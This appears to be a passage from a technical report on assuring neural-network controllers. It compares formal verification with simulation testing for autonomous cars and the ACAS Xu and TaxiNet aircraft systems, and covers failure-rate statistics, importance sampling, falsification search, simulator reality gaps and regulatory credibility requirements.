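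Retraining the bearing estimator makes every verdict in its matrix stale except R5's. Other changes affect fewer entries.

| Change | What lapses | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining or quantisation | all tests and proofs of the network | requirements, ODD cells, R5's unit test |
| New compiler, processor or batch size | measured shifts, rounding limits, tests on the target | proofs about the real-number network |
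| Bug found in the verifier | proofs that the bug could affect | tests, counterexamples that still replay |

Some property files need replacing too. R2 limits how far the estimate moves from its original value, and a file for it may contain the old network's estimate as a number. That file would check the wrong limits if it were run on the new network. The 50-hour limit in R4 is fixed and doesn't depend on the old network, so R4's file can stay.

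The verifier can reuse some of its earlier work. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes IVAN, a tool that starts with the case splits that succeeded on a related network. If retraining changes the example to y = ReLU(1.02x) − ReLU(0.98x + 0.5), the old split at x = 0 still works, because y is at most −0.46 on the right and at most 0 on the left. The verifier doesn't have to search for a split, but it does have to compute both bounds again, because the old bound of −0.5 on the right is now false.

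Conclusions themselves can be reused if the network stays the same and only the question changes. For example, if no input from −1 to 1 can turn the first unit on while the second is off, then no input from −0.5 to 0.5 can either. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* gives conditions under which this reuse is sound.

After a small change, such as fine-tuning, a verifier can bound the difference between the old and new networks' outputs. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) also mentions this approach. If the old estimate was provably at most 49 hours and the new one differs by at most 0.5 hours throughout the input set, the new one is at most 49.5 hours. Full retraining may change the outputs too much for this to help. The team has to repeat all the accuracy tests, because they have no similar shortcut.

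### Checks before accepting a "proved" entry

1. Compare the hash of the file that the verifier read with that of the file from which the team generated the deployed code. If they differ, ask for evidence about every step in between.
2. Find out whether the proof covers rounding. If it doesn't, ask for the distance between the proved bound and the required limit, and for a rounding limit that is smaller and holds over the whole input set.
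3. Ask for the order of operations, compiler options, batch size and number of threads in service, and whether anything can change them.
4. Have the team run the same version of the verifier, with the same settings, on properties with hidden counterexamples. The test networks should contain the same kinds of layer as the deployed one.
5. Ask for a certificate and check it with a separate program. If the verifier can't produce one, a second verifier that uses different methods is the next best thing.
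6. Run the deployed program on many inputs from the proved set, including those where an attack came closest to the limit. A single output beyond the limit is enough to reject the entry.
7. Check that the proof is newer than the last retraining, and that the property file contains no numbers from the old network.

If the second check fails but the others succeed, the team can still use the result. The entry should then read "proved for the real-number network, tested on the target" and give the number of test inputs and the largest shift measured.

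## Testing in simulation: how much is enough and when to believe it

A formal proof, even one that accounts for rounding, covers only what a network outputs for a stated set of inputs. To find out how often a car steered by that network leaves its lane, engineers simulate the whole car and count the failures. This works for a network of any size. But safety assessments require such low failure rates that measuring them takes a very large number of runs, and the count is unreliable if the simulation differs from the real world in ways that affect how often the car fails.

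### From the operational design domain to a failure rate

1. Divide the ODD into scenarios, such as merging onto a motorway or turning right across a pedestrian crossing, and specify the weather and the other road users in each. The National Academies suggest having several teams write requirements independently, because good agreement between them is a sign that the requirements are valid.
2. Estimate how often each scenario occurs per hour of driving, and choose a probability distribution for its details. If another car cuts in, the details include the gap, the speed difference and the duration of the manoeuvre.
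3. Draw the details at random and run the closed loop until the scenario ends. Record the software version and the random seed.
4. Score the run against the requirement. A pass or fail is enough for a failure rate, but a continuous score, such as the smallest distance to another vehicle, also shows near misses.
5. Compute the failure rate and an upper confidence bound. If scenario i occurs fᵢ times an hour and the car fails in a fraction pᵢ of its runs, the rate per hour is f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + … over all scenarios.

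### How many hours without a failure

Suppose engineers simulate n hours of ordinary driving and see no failures. If failures occur at random at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of this result is e^(−λn), which falls to 5% when λn is about 3. The 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n per hour.

The lane-keeping system in the highway case study must stay below 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. Showing this takes 3 × 10⁸ failure-free hours, or about 34 years on 1,000 simulators running in real time. At $1.20 an hour, a 2026 price for renting a machine with one graphics processor, the simulation would cost $360 million.

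A system that only just meets the target, with a true failure rate of exactly 10⁻⁸, has a 5% chance of completing this test without a failure, while a system with a tenth of that failure rate has a 74% chance. One failure raises the bound to 4.7/n and two raise it to 6.3/n, so a team can plan a longer campaign that allows a few failures. It has to choose the length beforehand, because if it keeps extending the campaign until the bound looks good, it no longer has 95% confidence.

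*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) made this argument well known for road vehicles. It gives the confidence after n failure-free miles as C = 1 − Rⁿ, where R is the probability of driving one mile without a failure. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, instead of only bounding it, would require about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers can't establish safety by test driving alone. At 25 miles per hour, the human death rate is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, some 27 times the lane-keeping target.

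Simulation removes the danger of real-world testing and some of its cost, but it relies on the same assumptions. The runs must be independent, so a thousand simulators replaying the same 200 recorded scenarios add little evidence. The simulated hours must have the same mix of conditions as the system will meet in service. The system must also stay unchanged, so if the team retrains the network after a failure, the count of hours restarts at zero.

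In a mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher objects that Kalra and Paddock ignore everything about a car except its mileage, when nobody would develop one without precautions that justify some confidence before it drives. A simplified example shows how much that confidence can help. Suppose other evidence makes a team 90% sure that the failure rate is 10⁻⁹ per hour, and the only alternative is a flaw that makes it 10⁻⁷. After 3 × 10⁷ failure-free hours, a tenth of the earlier figure, the probability of the flaw falls from 10% to about 0.6%. But a smaller flaw, with a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁸, would have a 55% chance of causing no failures in the same hours. The researcher accepts that strong claims remain hard to prove and that final confidence depends heavily on initial confidence.

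None of these figures depends on the size of the network. Doubling the network roughly doubles the time it takes to run at each simulated step, whereas a single extra unstable unit can double the number of cases a verifier has to check. The number of details that vary in a scenario doesn't affect the 3/n rule either, provided the team draws their values at random, but it does matter if the team tries to cover the possibilities systematically. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) tests an emergency-braking scenario with three variable details and a highway scenario with eleven. Trying every combination of ten values for each detail would take 1,000 runs for the braking scenario and 100 billion for the highway.

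### Estimating a small probability with fewer runs

Leaving out uneventful driving can greatly reduce simulation time. Suppose an analysis shows that the car can fail only when another vehicle cuts in, which happens once an hour and takes ten seconds. The team then needs 3 × 10⁸ simulated cut-ins, which take 35 days on 1,000 simulators instead of the 34 years needed to simulate every hour in full. This shortcut depends on the analysis being right that the car cannot fail in the other 3,590 seconds of each hour.

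Importance sampling reduces the number of cut-ins as well. Let p(x) be the real probability density of the details x. The engineer draws the details from another distribution, q(x), which makes failures more common, and corrects for this by weighting each failure:

estimate = (1/n) × Σ F(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here F is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it passes. A failure that q makes a thousand times more likely is given a weight of one thousandth, so on average the estimate equals the true probability.

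Suppose a car fails whenever a normally distributed sensor error exceeds 4 standard deviations. The probability of failure is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, and estimating it to within 20% by plain random sampling takes about 3 million runs. If the engineer instead draws errors from a distribution centred on 4 standard deviations rather than 0, half the runs fail. Each failure is then weighted by the error's probability density under the original distribution divided by its density under the new one. This weight is about 1/3,000 for an error of exactly 4 standard deviations and smaller for larger errors. About 430 runs then give the same precision.

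The estimate can be badly wrong if there is a failure region that the engineer doesn't know about. If the car also fails for errors below −4, the true probability is twice as high, but only about one run in 10¹⁵ would land in that region. Without such a run, the estimate would settle at half the true value with a misleadingly small error bar. If a run did land there, its weight would be over 20 billion and would ruin the estimate. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies the method to language models, calls this problem under-coverage.

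Adaptive methods try to avoid it by adjusting several sampling distributions as results come in, so that each can cover a different failure region. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) presents one such method, which accurately estimated probabilities from 10⁻² down to 10⁻⁵ in numerical examples. The method's advantage over two other adaptive methods grew as failures became rarer and the number of dimensions increased. But with one cut-in an hour, 10⁻⁵ per cut-in is still a thousand times the lane-keeping target. Ordinary error bars also assume a large sample. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator whose guarantee holds for a finite sample.

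Extra dimensions make importance sampling harder because their weights are multiplied together. Doubling the spread of a sensor error that has no bearing on the failure raises the number of runs needed by a factor of about 1.5. Doing this for ten such errors raises it by a factor of about 60, and for a hundred, by about 10¹⁸. A simulation that draws fresh noise at every time step easily has hundreds of dimensions, so the engineer has to know which of them affect the failure.

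### Finding failures without estimating their rate

A developer who wants to repair a system needs examples of failures, and it doesn't matter if the search for them is biased. Engineers call this search falsification, and it takes far fewer runs than estimating the failure rate.

Adaptive stress testing trains an adversary by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, applied it to the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. A car cuts in ahead of the truck, and at each step the adversary adds an error a to the position at which the truck perceives it. The adversary's reward is

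- log p(a) at each ordinary step, so that likely errors cost less than unlikely ones
- 0 if the run ends in a collision
- −α − c × d if it ends without one, where d is the smallest distance to the car

The constants α and c determine how much weight the adversary gives to causing a collision compared with keeping the errors plausible. In the trials, when α was small, the errors were more plausible but caused fewer collisions.

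Warner and colleagues also tried diffusion-based failure sampling. This method trains a generator of error sequences, keeps the 30% of samples that bring the vehicles closest together, retrains the generator on them and repeats. Each method had 1,000 training runs before the evaluation.

| Method | Evaluation runs | Runs with a collision | Average log-probability of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
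| Random errors | 2,000 | 0 | no collisions |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 95% | −2,870 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3% | −1,491 |

The 2,000 random runs put an upper bound of 0.15% on the collision probability per cut-in for this error model. The other two percentages describe the search methods and don't measure the truck's risk. If the logarithms are natural, a typical collision from stress testing is around 10⁶⁰⁰ times less likely than one from diffusion-based sampling, though the comparison is rough because runs end at different times. The stress-testing collisions also tended to follow a single pattern. Diffusion-based sampling found only nine collisions, but they were more varied and about as likely as ordinary random errors. In four of the nine, the truck would have had to brake harder than it can to avoid the collision. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five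 to the planner.

Warner and colleagues treat the error model as the worst that a sensor specification would allow, so that a sensor meeting the specification should be at least as safe as the simulated one. This is reasonable for the size of the errors, but the model appears to draw each step's error separately. The simulated truck would therefore almost never perceive the car as two metres farther ahead than it is for several seconds in a row. Real perception errors often persist, as the runs of missed lane markings showed.

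Search-based falsification uses an evolutionary algorithm in place of a trained adversary. Sorokin and colleagues begin the emergency-braking test with 20 scenarios spread over the permitted speeds and distances. They run each scenario and score it by how close the car came to violating the requirement. They then combine values from the most dangerous scenarios, change some slightly, and run the new scenarios. A run fails if the car is still moving within a metre of the pedestrian. In three hours, the search found 76 failures on average in a detailed simulator. A simplified simulator allowed almost twice as many runs, but only 17 of its failures also occurred in the detailed one.

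SimFusion uses both a fast simulator and a detailed one. A classifier, trained on scenarios that had run in both, predicts whether the two will agree on a new scenario. If so, the fast simulator runs it, and otherwise the detailed one does. This method found 247 confirmed failures in the braking test. On average over three scenarios, it found 2.1 times as many failures as the detailed simulator alone. It is good for finding faults, but its passes are weak evidence of safety. When Sorokin and colleagues reran a sample of the braking scenarios that had passed in the fast simulator, 20% failed in the detailed one. The search also concentrates on scenarios where the car endangers pedestrians, so its 60% failure rate (247 of about 410 runs) doesn't estimate how often the car would do so in ordinary driving.

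In learned adversarial traffic, the surrounding cars are trained to create situations in which the system under test may fail. In the best-known version, published in *Nature* in 2023, Feng and colleagues trained background vehicles to drive normally most of the time and dangerously only at moments when it could matter, and weighted the results by importance sampling. This made testing 10³ to 10⁵ times faster and still gave a crash rate. Without such weights, adversarial traffic is useful only for falsification, meaning finding failures. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) counts 29 studies that try to make simulated road users behave more like real ones, for example by imitating recorded drivers or by reinforcement learning. A team can combine realism with adversarial testing by starting from traffic that fits recorded driving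 and limiting how far the adversary may depart from it.

### An error in the scenario mix

Every estimate of a failure rate, with or without importance sampling, depends on how often each operating condition occurs in service. For example, if a car fails 10⁻⁹ times an hour in clear weather and 8 × 10⁻⁷ times an hour in fog, its overall failure rate depends on how much of its driving is in fog.

| Share of driving in fog | Overall failure rate per hour |
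|---|---|
| 1% (assumed) | 0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 8 × 10⁻⁹ = 0.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 2% (actual) | 0.98 × 10⁻⁹ + 16 × 10⁻⁹ = 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ |

The car meets the target of 10⁻⁸ with the assumed mix but not with the actual one. With plain sampling, the team would need about 10¹⁰ simulated hours to estimate the assumed rate to within 20%. The error of one percentage point in the share of fog changes the rate by 89%, and the team could not detect that error by running more simulations.

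Reporting a separate failure rate for each condition lets anyone recompute the total when better weather data arrives or the operator moves to a foggier region. But the frequency of rare conditions is hard to measure. To show with 95% confidence that people walk along an unlit carriageway less than once in 10 million hours of driving, a team needs 30 million hours of recordings in which nobody does. Collecting those recordings takes nearly as much driving as the road tests that simulation was meant to replace.

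### The same test in simulation and on a real vehicle

A simulator can miss failures that happen on the road, which gives developers false confidence, or produce failures that never happen there, which wastes their time. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, found both errors when they ran the same tests with a small model car on indoor tracks and with a digital copy of the car and tracks. They also tried mixed reality, in which the real car drives while the computer inserts simulated objects into its real sensor data.

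| System and test | Failures, real car | Failures, simulation | Failures, mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, obstacle on a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lidar system, obstacle on a bend | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The easier tests, which placed obstacles on straight sections, produced no failures anywhere, so a team that had run only those tests would have concluded that its simulator was accurate.

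With so few runs, a difference as large as four failures against zero would turn up about one time in 13 even if the lidar system really failed equally often on the track and in simulation. A further experiment makes the result more convincing. When Lambertenghi and colleagues gave the lidar system the true positions of the obstacles, it passed all eight runs both on the track and in simulation. The failures therefore came from perception, and they didn't appear in simulation because the simulated sensor data was too clean. The simulator's model of the car's motion was also inaccurate, with left turns 45% too tight, but this mattered less.

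Few studies make such comparisons. The 2026 survey by Lambertenghi and colleagues covers 235 studies of the gap between simulated and real driving. Of these, 132 compare simulation directly with reality, but mostly by how similar the sensor data or the driving looks. Only 34 measure safety outcomes such as collisions, and eight of those report pass rates or how often a system had to give up control. A simulator with realistic images or vehicle paths may still produce wrong test results.

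Comparing two simulators is less expensive than comparing one with a real road. In experiments by Sorokin and colleagues, a fast simulator and a detailed one agreed on 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for the other. Nearly all of that agreement was on passes, and both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7% of scenarios. The paper is inconsistent about which kind of disagreement was more common and which figures belong to which system. On any reading, the fast simulator reproduced no more than about a quarter of the failures that occurred in the detailed one.

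*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes running tests on several simulators and prioritising results that match across them. This is a sensible way to choose which failures to investigate first, but not a good reason to discard the others, which may appear only with a realistic sensor or tyre model. Matching results can also be wrong if the simulators share an omission. For example, if none of them models lens glare, the tests will miss any accidents that glare would cause.

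### The same test twice

Some simulators give different results when the same test is repeated. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran 220 standard scenarios ten times each in CARLA, a widely used detailed simulator (*Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*). The number of safety violations varied between runs in 96 scenarios (43.6%). Collisions with other vehicles were among the least repeatable results. In one scenario, a neighbouring car sometimes cut in ahead of the test car and caused a severe crash, and sometimes stayed behind and caused a mild one. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios varied, though those tests used a different driving system and different scenarios.

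The runs usually diverged while the simulator was still setting up the scene. Osikowicz and colleagues suspect rounding, parallel tasks that finish in a varying order, and code that depends on the computer's clock instead of simulated time. They also mention a known fault in how this version of CARLA detects collisions, which might explain some of the variation.

Random variation does not harm a failure-rate estimate if it represents something real, such as the unpredictability of drivers. Variation caused by the order in which a processor finishes its tasks has no counterpart on the road. It also misleads a search. For example, an evolutionary search may drop a dangerous scenario because that scenario happened to pass once. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) investigated this problem for testing methods that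 use randomised algorithms.

Repeating each test ten times may not be enough, because a scenario that fails one time in ten still has a 35% chance of passing all ten. Before a long campaign, a team should run a few hundred scenarios repeatedly with fixed random seeds. If a scenario's results differ between runs, the team should look for the cause in the simulator before attributing any of the results to the car.

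### Rendered and generated worlds

The experiments with the model car suggest that better sensor data would remove much of the gap, and much recent work on simulators aims to provide it. Neural rendering builds a three-dimensional model of a street from recorded drives, then produces the images a camera would take from positions the recording car never visited. Generative simulators use a trained model, often a diffusion model, to produce new scenes. The 2026 survey includes both kinds and classes their output as synthetic, even when a model has learned its appearance from real measurements.

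Developers commonly judge these images by scoring their similarity to real ones. Such a score averages over the whole image, so it can be excellent even when a distant cyclist has blended into a hedge, and that cyclist may be the only part that matters to a perception network. A more relevant test is to render the same views that a real camera recorded, feed both versions to the network and compare its errors. If the network misses 2% of pedestrians in the real images and 1% in the rendered ones, simulation understates the miss rate by half.

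This check works only where a recording exists. If the simulated car leaves the recorded path, or the generator adds a snowstorm, there is no real image to compare. A generator is also least reliable where it had few training examples, which includes most of the dangerous situations that engineers want to simulate. Its images can still help find failures, since engineers can try to reproduce each failure on a test track. Using the images to estimate a failure rate requires much more trust, because if the generator leaves out a hazard, the car passes without being tested on it.

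### What regulators ask of a simulator

In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must validate their systems through simulation, track tests and road trials, and ensure that virtual test tools "meet strict credibility criteria". GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulations, lists one part of the package as UN Regulation 185. A parallel Global Technical Regulation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires the same three kinds of test, plus a safety case and in-service monitoring.

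The regulations for automated driving systems (ADS) rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods, according to the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group in a meeting report reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs. They therefore differ from a conventional crash test, which has a fixed pass mark. The *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, as described by GlobalAutoRegs, sets explanations and examples beside the regulatory text and covers frameworks for assessing simulation credibility.

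The European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, on the approval of fully automated vehicles, is more specific about what credibility involves. The manufacturer has to show what the simulator can do and the risks of using it, how accurately it reproduces real measurements, and whether its data and algorithms are correct. The assessment also covers the training and experience users need, and whether the simulator suits the ODD. Most of this is evidence about how a company builds and runs its simulator, which an assessor can audit without repeating the tests.

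Accuracy is the hardest of these to establish, because the 3/n rule applies to the simulator too. Suppose a manufacturer repeats 300 simulated cut-ins on a test track, and the real car never fails where the simulated one passed. At 95% confidence, the simulator could still miss a failure in up to 1% of cut-ins. At one cut-in an hour, that is up to 0.01 missed failures an hour, a million times the lane-keeping target.

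The manufacturer can't afford enough track tests to close a gap of that size, so it has to make its case by validating each part of the simulator. It can measure braking distances on wet and dry roads and compare them with the vehicle model, and run the perception network on matched real and rendered images, separately for each condition in the ODD. An assessor should check that these comparisons include the conditions in which the simulated car came closest to failing, because a small simulator error is most likely to change the verdict there.

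## Systems examined by both proof and simulation

For a few systems, researchers have used both proof and simulation on the same networks, so we can check what each method missed. The best-documented case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, whose networks appear in several earlier examples.

Once a second, ACAS Xu advises the aircraft to do nothing ("clear of conflict") or to turn left or right, either weakly (1.5 degrees per second) or strongly (3 degrees per second). The advice originally came from a table of more than 2 GB. An early prototype compresses the table into 45 networks that together take up less than 3 MB, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. Each network has 300 hidden units and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its bearing,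 its relative heading and the speeds of both aircraft.

### Ten properties of single decisions

*Reluplex* tested ten properties of these networks in 2017. The 2026 verification competition used the same ten but checked properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks, for a total of 186 queries. Ladner and colleagues list the results by number without naming the property each one tests. The last column of this table assumes that the results follow the original order, which fits the pattern of verdicts.

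| | Situation and required output | Result, 2017 | Time, 2017 | Result, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower: "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | 41 hold, 4 timed out | 110 hours | 45 hold |
| 2 | Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 1 holds, 35 violated | 23 hours | 6 hold, 39 violated |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching: not "clear of conflict" | 42 hold | 7.8 hours | 42 hold, 3 violated |
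| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, flying away more slowly: not "clear of conflict" | 42 hold | 3.5 hours | 42 hold, 3 violated |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right | holds | 5.4 hours | holds |
| 6 | Intruder at least 12,000 feet away and not ahead: "clear of conflict" | holds | 50 hours | holds |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: no strong turn | timed out | | violated |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | violated | 11 hours | violated |
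| 9 | Intruder near after "weak right": strong left | holds | 28 hours | holds |
| 10 | Intruder at least 36,000 feet away, to the left: "clear of conflict" | holds | 5.5 hours | holds |

The 2017 runs took about ten days of computing, not counting the five that timed out. In 2026 each query had a limit of 116 seconds, and α,β-CROWN, vibecheck and PyRAT each answered all 186. PyRAT took about ten seconds on property 6, compared with 50 hours in 2017. Faster hardware accounts for some of the speedup.

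A violation can mean that the property was wrong. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice even when the intruder is far away. The 2017 team considered this acceptable, so the violations of property 2 didn't count against the networks. The new violations of properties 3 and 4 come from networks that the team had left out. Those networks apply when the aircraft will stay vertically separated for about another minute, so doing nothing is reasonable. Checking property 8 did expose a fault, an input where the network disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already found this discrepancy, and the team planned to retrain the network.

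In 2017 Reluplex reported that 35 of 36 networks violated property 2, but in 2026 several tools proved the property for two of them. One of the original counterexamples was therefore probably wrong, possibly because of rounding, since Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic without a guarantee of soundness.

### Why these proofs don't keep aircraft apart

Property 3 rules out doing nothing when an intruder is coming straight at the aircraft, but it applies only when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and both aircraft are flying at 960 feet per second or more. At that distance and speed, they will meet in less than a second. A strong turn in that time moves the aircraft about 20 feet sideways. The developers define a near collision as anything closer than 500 feet horizontally at the same altitude, so satisfying the property does not ensure that the aircraft avoids one.

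A wider range of distances would help, but the property would still cover only one decision. A network could output a left turn now and a right turn a second later, satisfying property 3 both times while the aircraft flies roughly straight. The previous advisory also determines which network runs next, so a property of one network doesn't cover what happens after the switch. Finding out whether the aircraft stay apart requires analysing the networks together with the motion of both aircraft over a whole encounter.

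### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, did this by starting from the near collisions.

1. Divide all near-collision states into cells by position, speed, heading, previous advisory and whether the aircraft are changing altitude relative to each other. The coarsest grid has 1,267,200 cells.
2. For each cell, compute exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
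3. Round those earlier states to a grid, run the networks on them, and keep the states in which the system would have given the advisory that leads to the near collision.
4. Repeat until no earlier states remain, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system's range ends. In the latter case, a complete path to a near collision exists.

Bak and Tran's method only has to run the networks, so their size and type don't matter, but the number of inputs must be small. The drawback is that a proof covers a version of the system that rounds its inputs. Bak and Tran replay each counterexample on the original networks to confirm that it also occurs there. If it doesn't, they halve the grid spacing and search again.

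The search assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to each advisory and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. Even so, it usually found a near collision that also occurred with the original networks in less than a minute on a server with 128 virtual processors. In one case the system orders a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but its own aircraft is too slow to get clear. In another, the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path and the system turns it back.

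A third encounter lasts 159 seconds. A few seconds before the end, the intruder passes directly behind the aircraft and its bearing jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. At that moment the advice switches from weak left to strong right. Bak and Tran consider the jump a strong candidate for the cause. A local robustness check would probably miss this fault, because the two bearings describe almost the same situation but lie at opposite ends of the input range.

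A proof also shows that the rounded system has no near collisions when its own aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, under the same assumptions and with separation checked once per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. But 1,000 feet per second is about 1,100 km/h, faster than an airliner cruises, and the original networks have a near collision at 964 feet per second. A team could also use the rounding in the aircraft, as the safety net for HCAS does, so that the proof applies to the system that flies.

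### The same system in simulation

The developers had relied on simulated encounters with realistic manoeuvres and sensor noise. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) gives results for 10 million such encounters. Its networks have 45 units per layer, while the verified ones have 50, so they may not be exactly the same.

| Version | Near collisions per 10 million encounters |
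|---|---|
| Original table, updated | 1,472 |
| 45 networks, first version | 1,846 |
| After removing a sudden jump from the training data | 1,564 |
| After also training on the costs that the system adds in flight | 1,451 |

These figures guided the redesign. The first version had 25% more near collisions than the table, and two changes to the training removed the difference. If every encounter counts equally, the final gap of 21 near collisions is well within chance, so the networks are about as safe as the table by this measure. None of the proofs discussed here could have shown this, because they don't estimate how often events occur.

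An average can hide collisions that the system causes. A system that prevents a thousand near collisions and creates ten looks good on average, and the case in which it turns the aircraft back into danger would be one of those ten. Developers can look for such cases by simulating each encounter with and without the system and counting those that go wrong only when the system is used, but they will find only cases that the simulation samples.

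To measure how much random sampling misses, Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters. They used the same ideal assumptions as in their search and drew the starting states evenly from the whole operating range. When both aircraft stayed at the same altitude, each batch contained 17 near collisions on average. When the aircraft's relative altitude was changing, the average was 0.07, so a single batch had a 93% chance of containing none.

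| Fastest own aircraft in any near collision found | Simulation | Backward search |
|---|---|---|
| Same altitude | 452 ft/s | 882 ft/s |
| Changing relative altitude | 343 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

Someone who had only the simulations might conclude that aircraft flying faster than 500 feet per second were safe. But the search doesn't show how often, if ever, an encounter at 964 feet per second would occur. Neither does the even sampling, since real traffic isn't spread evenly over speeds and directions. The developers' simulations with realistic encounters are better evidence of the failure rate in service, even though they may contain none of the high-speed failures.

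### A taxiing aircraft with a learned camera

Backward search is practical for ACAS Xu because a few numbers describe each encounter. TaxiNet, the network from Boeing's experimental taxiing system, works from camera images instead. In 2020 Fremont and colleagues tested that system in the flight simulator X-Plane, searching for conditions that made the aircraft stray from the centreline. They traced the failures to several causes and retrained the network, which eliminated some of the failures. The results cover only the conditions the search tried, as X-Plane renders them.

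A proof needs a defined set of inputs, and *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that there is no established way to model the range of real images mathematically. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) avoids this problem by replacing the camera with a generative network, which produces an image from the aircraft's sideways position and heading error. The generator also takes two latent variables as inputs, which account for other differences between images. The generator and TaxiNet together form one network with two state inputs and two latent inputs, which is small enough for the usual closed-loop methods.

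The combined network is now easy to verify. The 2026 competition included 60 queries about it, each on whether the steering output stays close to a simple linear formula over a small region. Nine tools answered all 60, proving the property for 59 and finding a counterexample for the other.

The proof covers only images that the generator can produce. Suppose tyre marks make TaxiNet estimate every position 2 metres too far to the right, and the generator cannot draw tyre marks. The steering rule given earlier sets the wheel straight when the estimated position and heading are both zero, so the aircraft settles 2 metres left of the centreline. A proof that it stays within 1 metre of the centreline could still be correct for every generated image.

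A team can test for this with recorded images whose true position and heading are known. For each image, the team checks whether TaxiNet's output lies within the range it produces on the generator's images for the same position and heading. If 3,000 independent images all pass, the team can say with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of images from the same source would fail. So even with a formal proof of the closed loop, the claim about the real aircraft depends on a test of the camera model.

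Generators make mistakes. In another benchmark at the competition, a generator draws an image for a given distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. Verifiers check whether the two distances agree to within a stated margin. α,β-CROWN and vibecheck each proved 8 of the 21 properties and found counterexamples to 12. The second network could also be at fault, since it is learned too.

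### Closed loops in general

The annual ARCH competition tests closed-loop verifiers on control problems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes this year's round, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks. The networks are small, with at most a thousand units and 12 inputs.

The tools start with a set of possible states and bound the network's output over that set. They then work out where the machine could be by the next control step, enclose the result in a slightly larger set that is easier to handle, and repeat from that larger set, so the errors compound. If each step makes the set 2% too wide, and nothing in the system pulls the states back together, the set is 2.7 times as wide as it should be after 50 steps and about 20,000 times as wide after 500.

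All four tools proved a 50-step adaptive cruise control problem safe within about three seconds. Only CORA proved a 500-step problem with a pole balanced on a cart, and it had to reduce the set of starting states to 40% of its width in each of four dimensions, which leaves less than 3% of the original volume.

Difficulty depends on more than the number of steps. The quadrotor problem also has 50 steps, but its state has 12 variables. CORA proved it in 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach needed 58 minutes after dividing the starting set into 1,024 parts. JuliaReach could prove it only for a starting set one hundredth as wide in each of six dimensions. No tool proved the full spacecraft-docking problem, although simulations suggest that the controller works. CORA's computed set grew uncontrollably, while its simulated runs stayed stable.

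A simulated run avoids this growth because it follows one state at a time, so 500 steps take only about ten times as long as 50. It is also a quick way to show that a controller fails. In the aeroplane problem, JuliaReach started from the highest value of every variable and found a violation within seven control steps. The simulated docking runs succeed, but they leave open whether the controller could fail from another starting state.

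One benchmark is a simplified collision-avoidance system that tells a pilot to climb or descend but leaves the pilot some choice of acceleration. For one starting descent rate, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved that the aircraft stays clear if the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, and found a near collision if the pilot always picks the worst one. The networks are identical in both cases, so no property of the networks alone could distinguish the safe case from the unsafe one.

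How often a controller updates its output can also change the verification result. In a pendulum problem, three tools proved that the controller works when it updates its output every 0.05 seconds. The fourth tool, immrax, treats the output as changing continuously, and the same controller fails under that condition.

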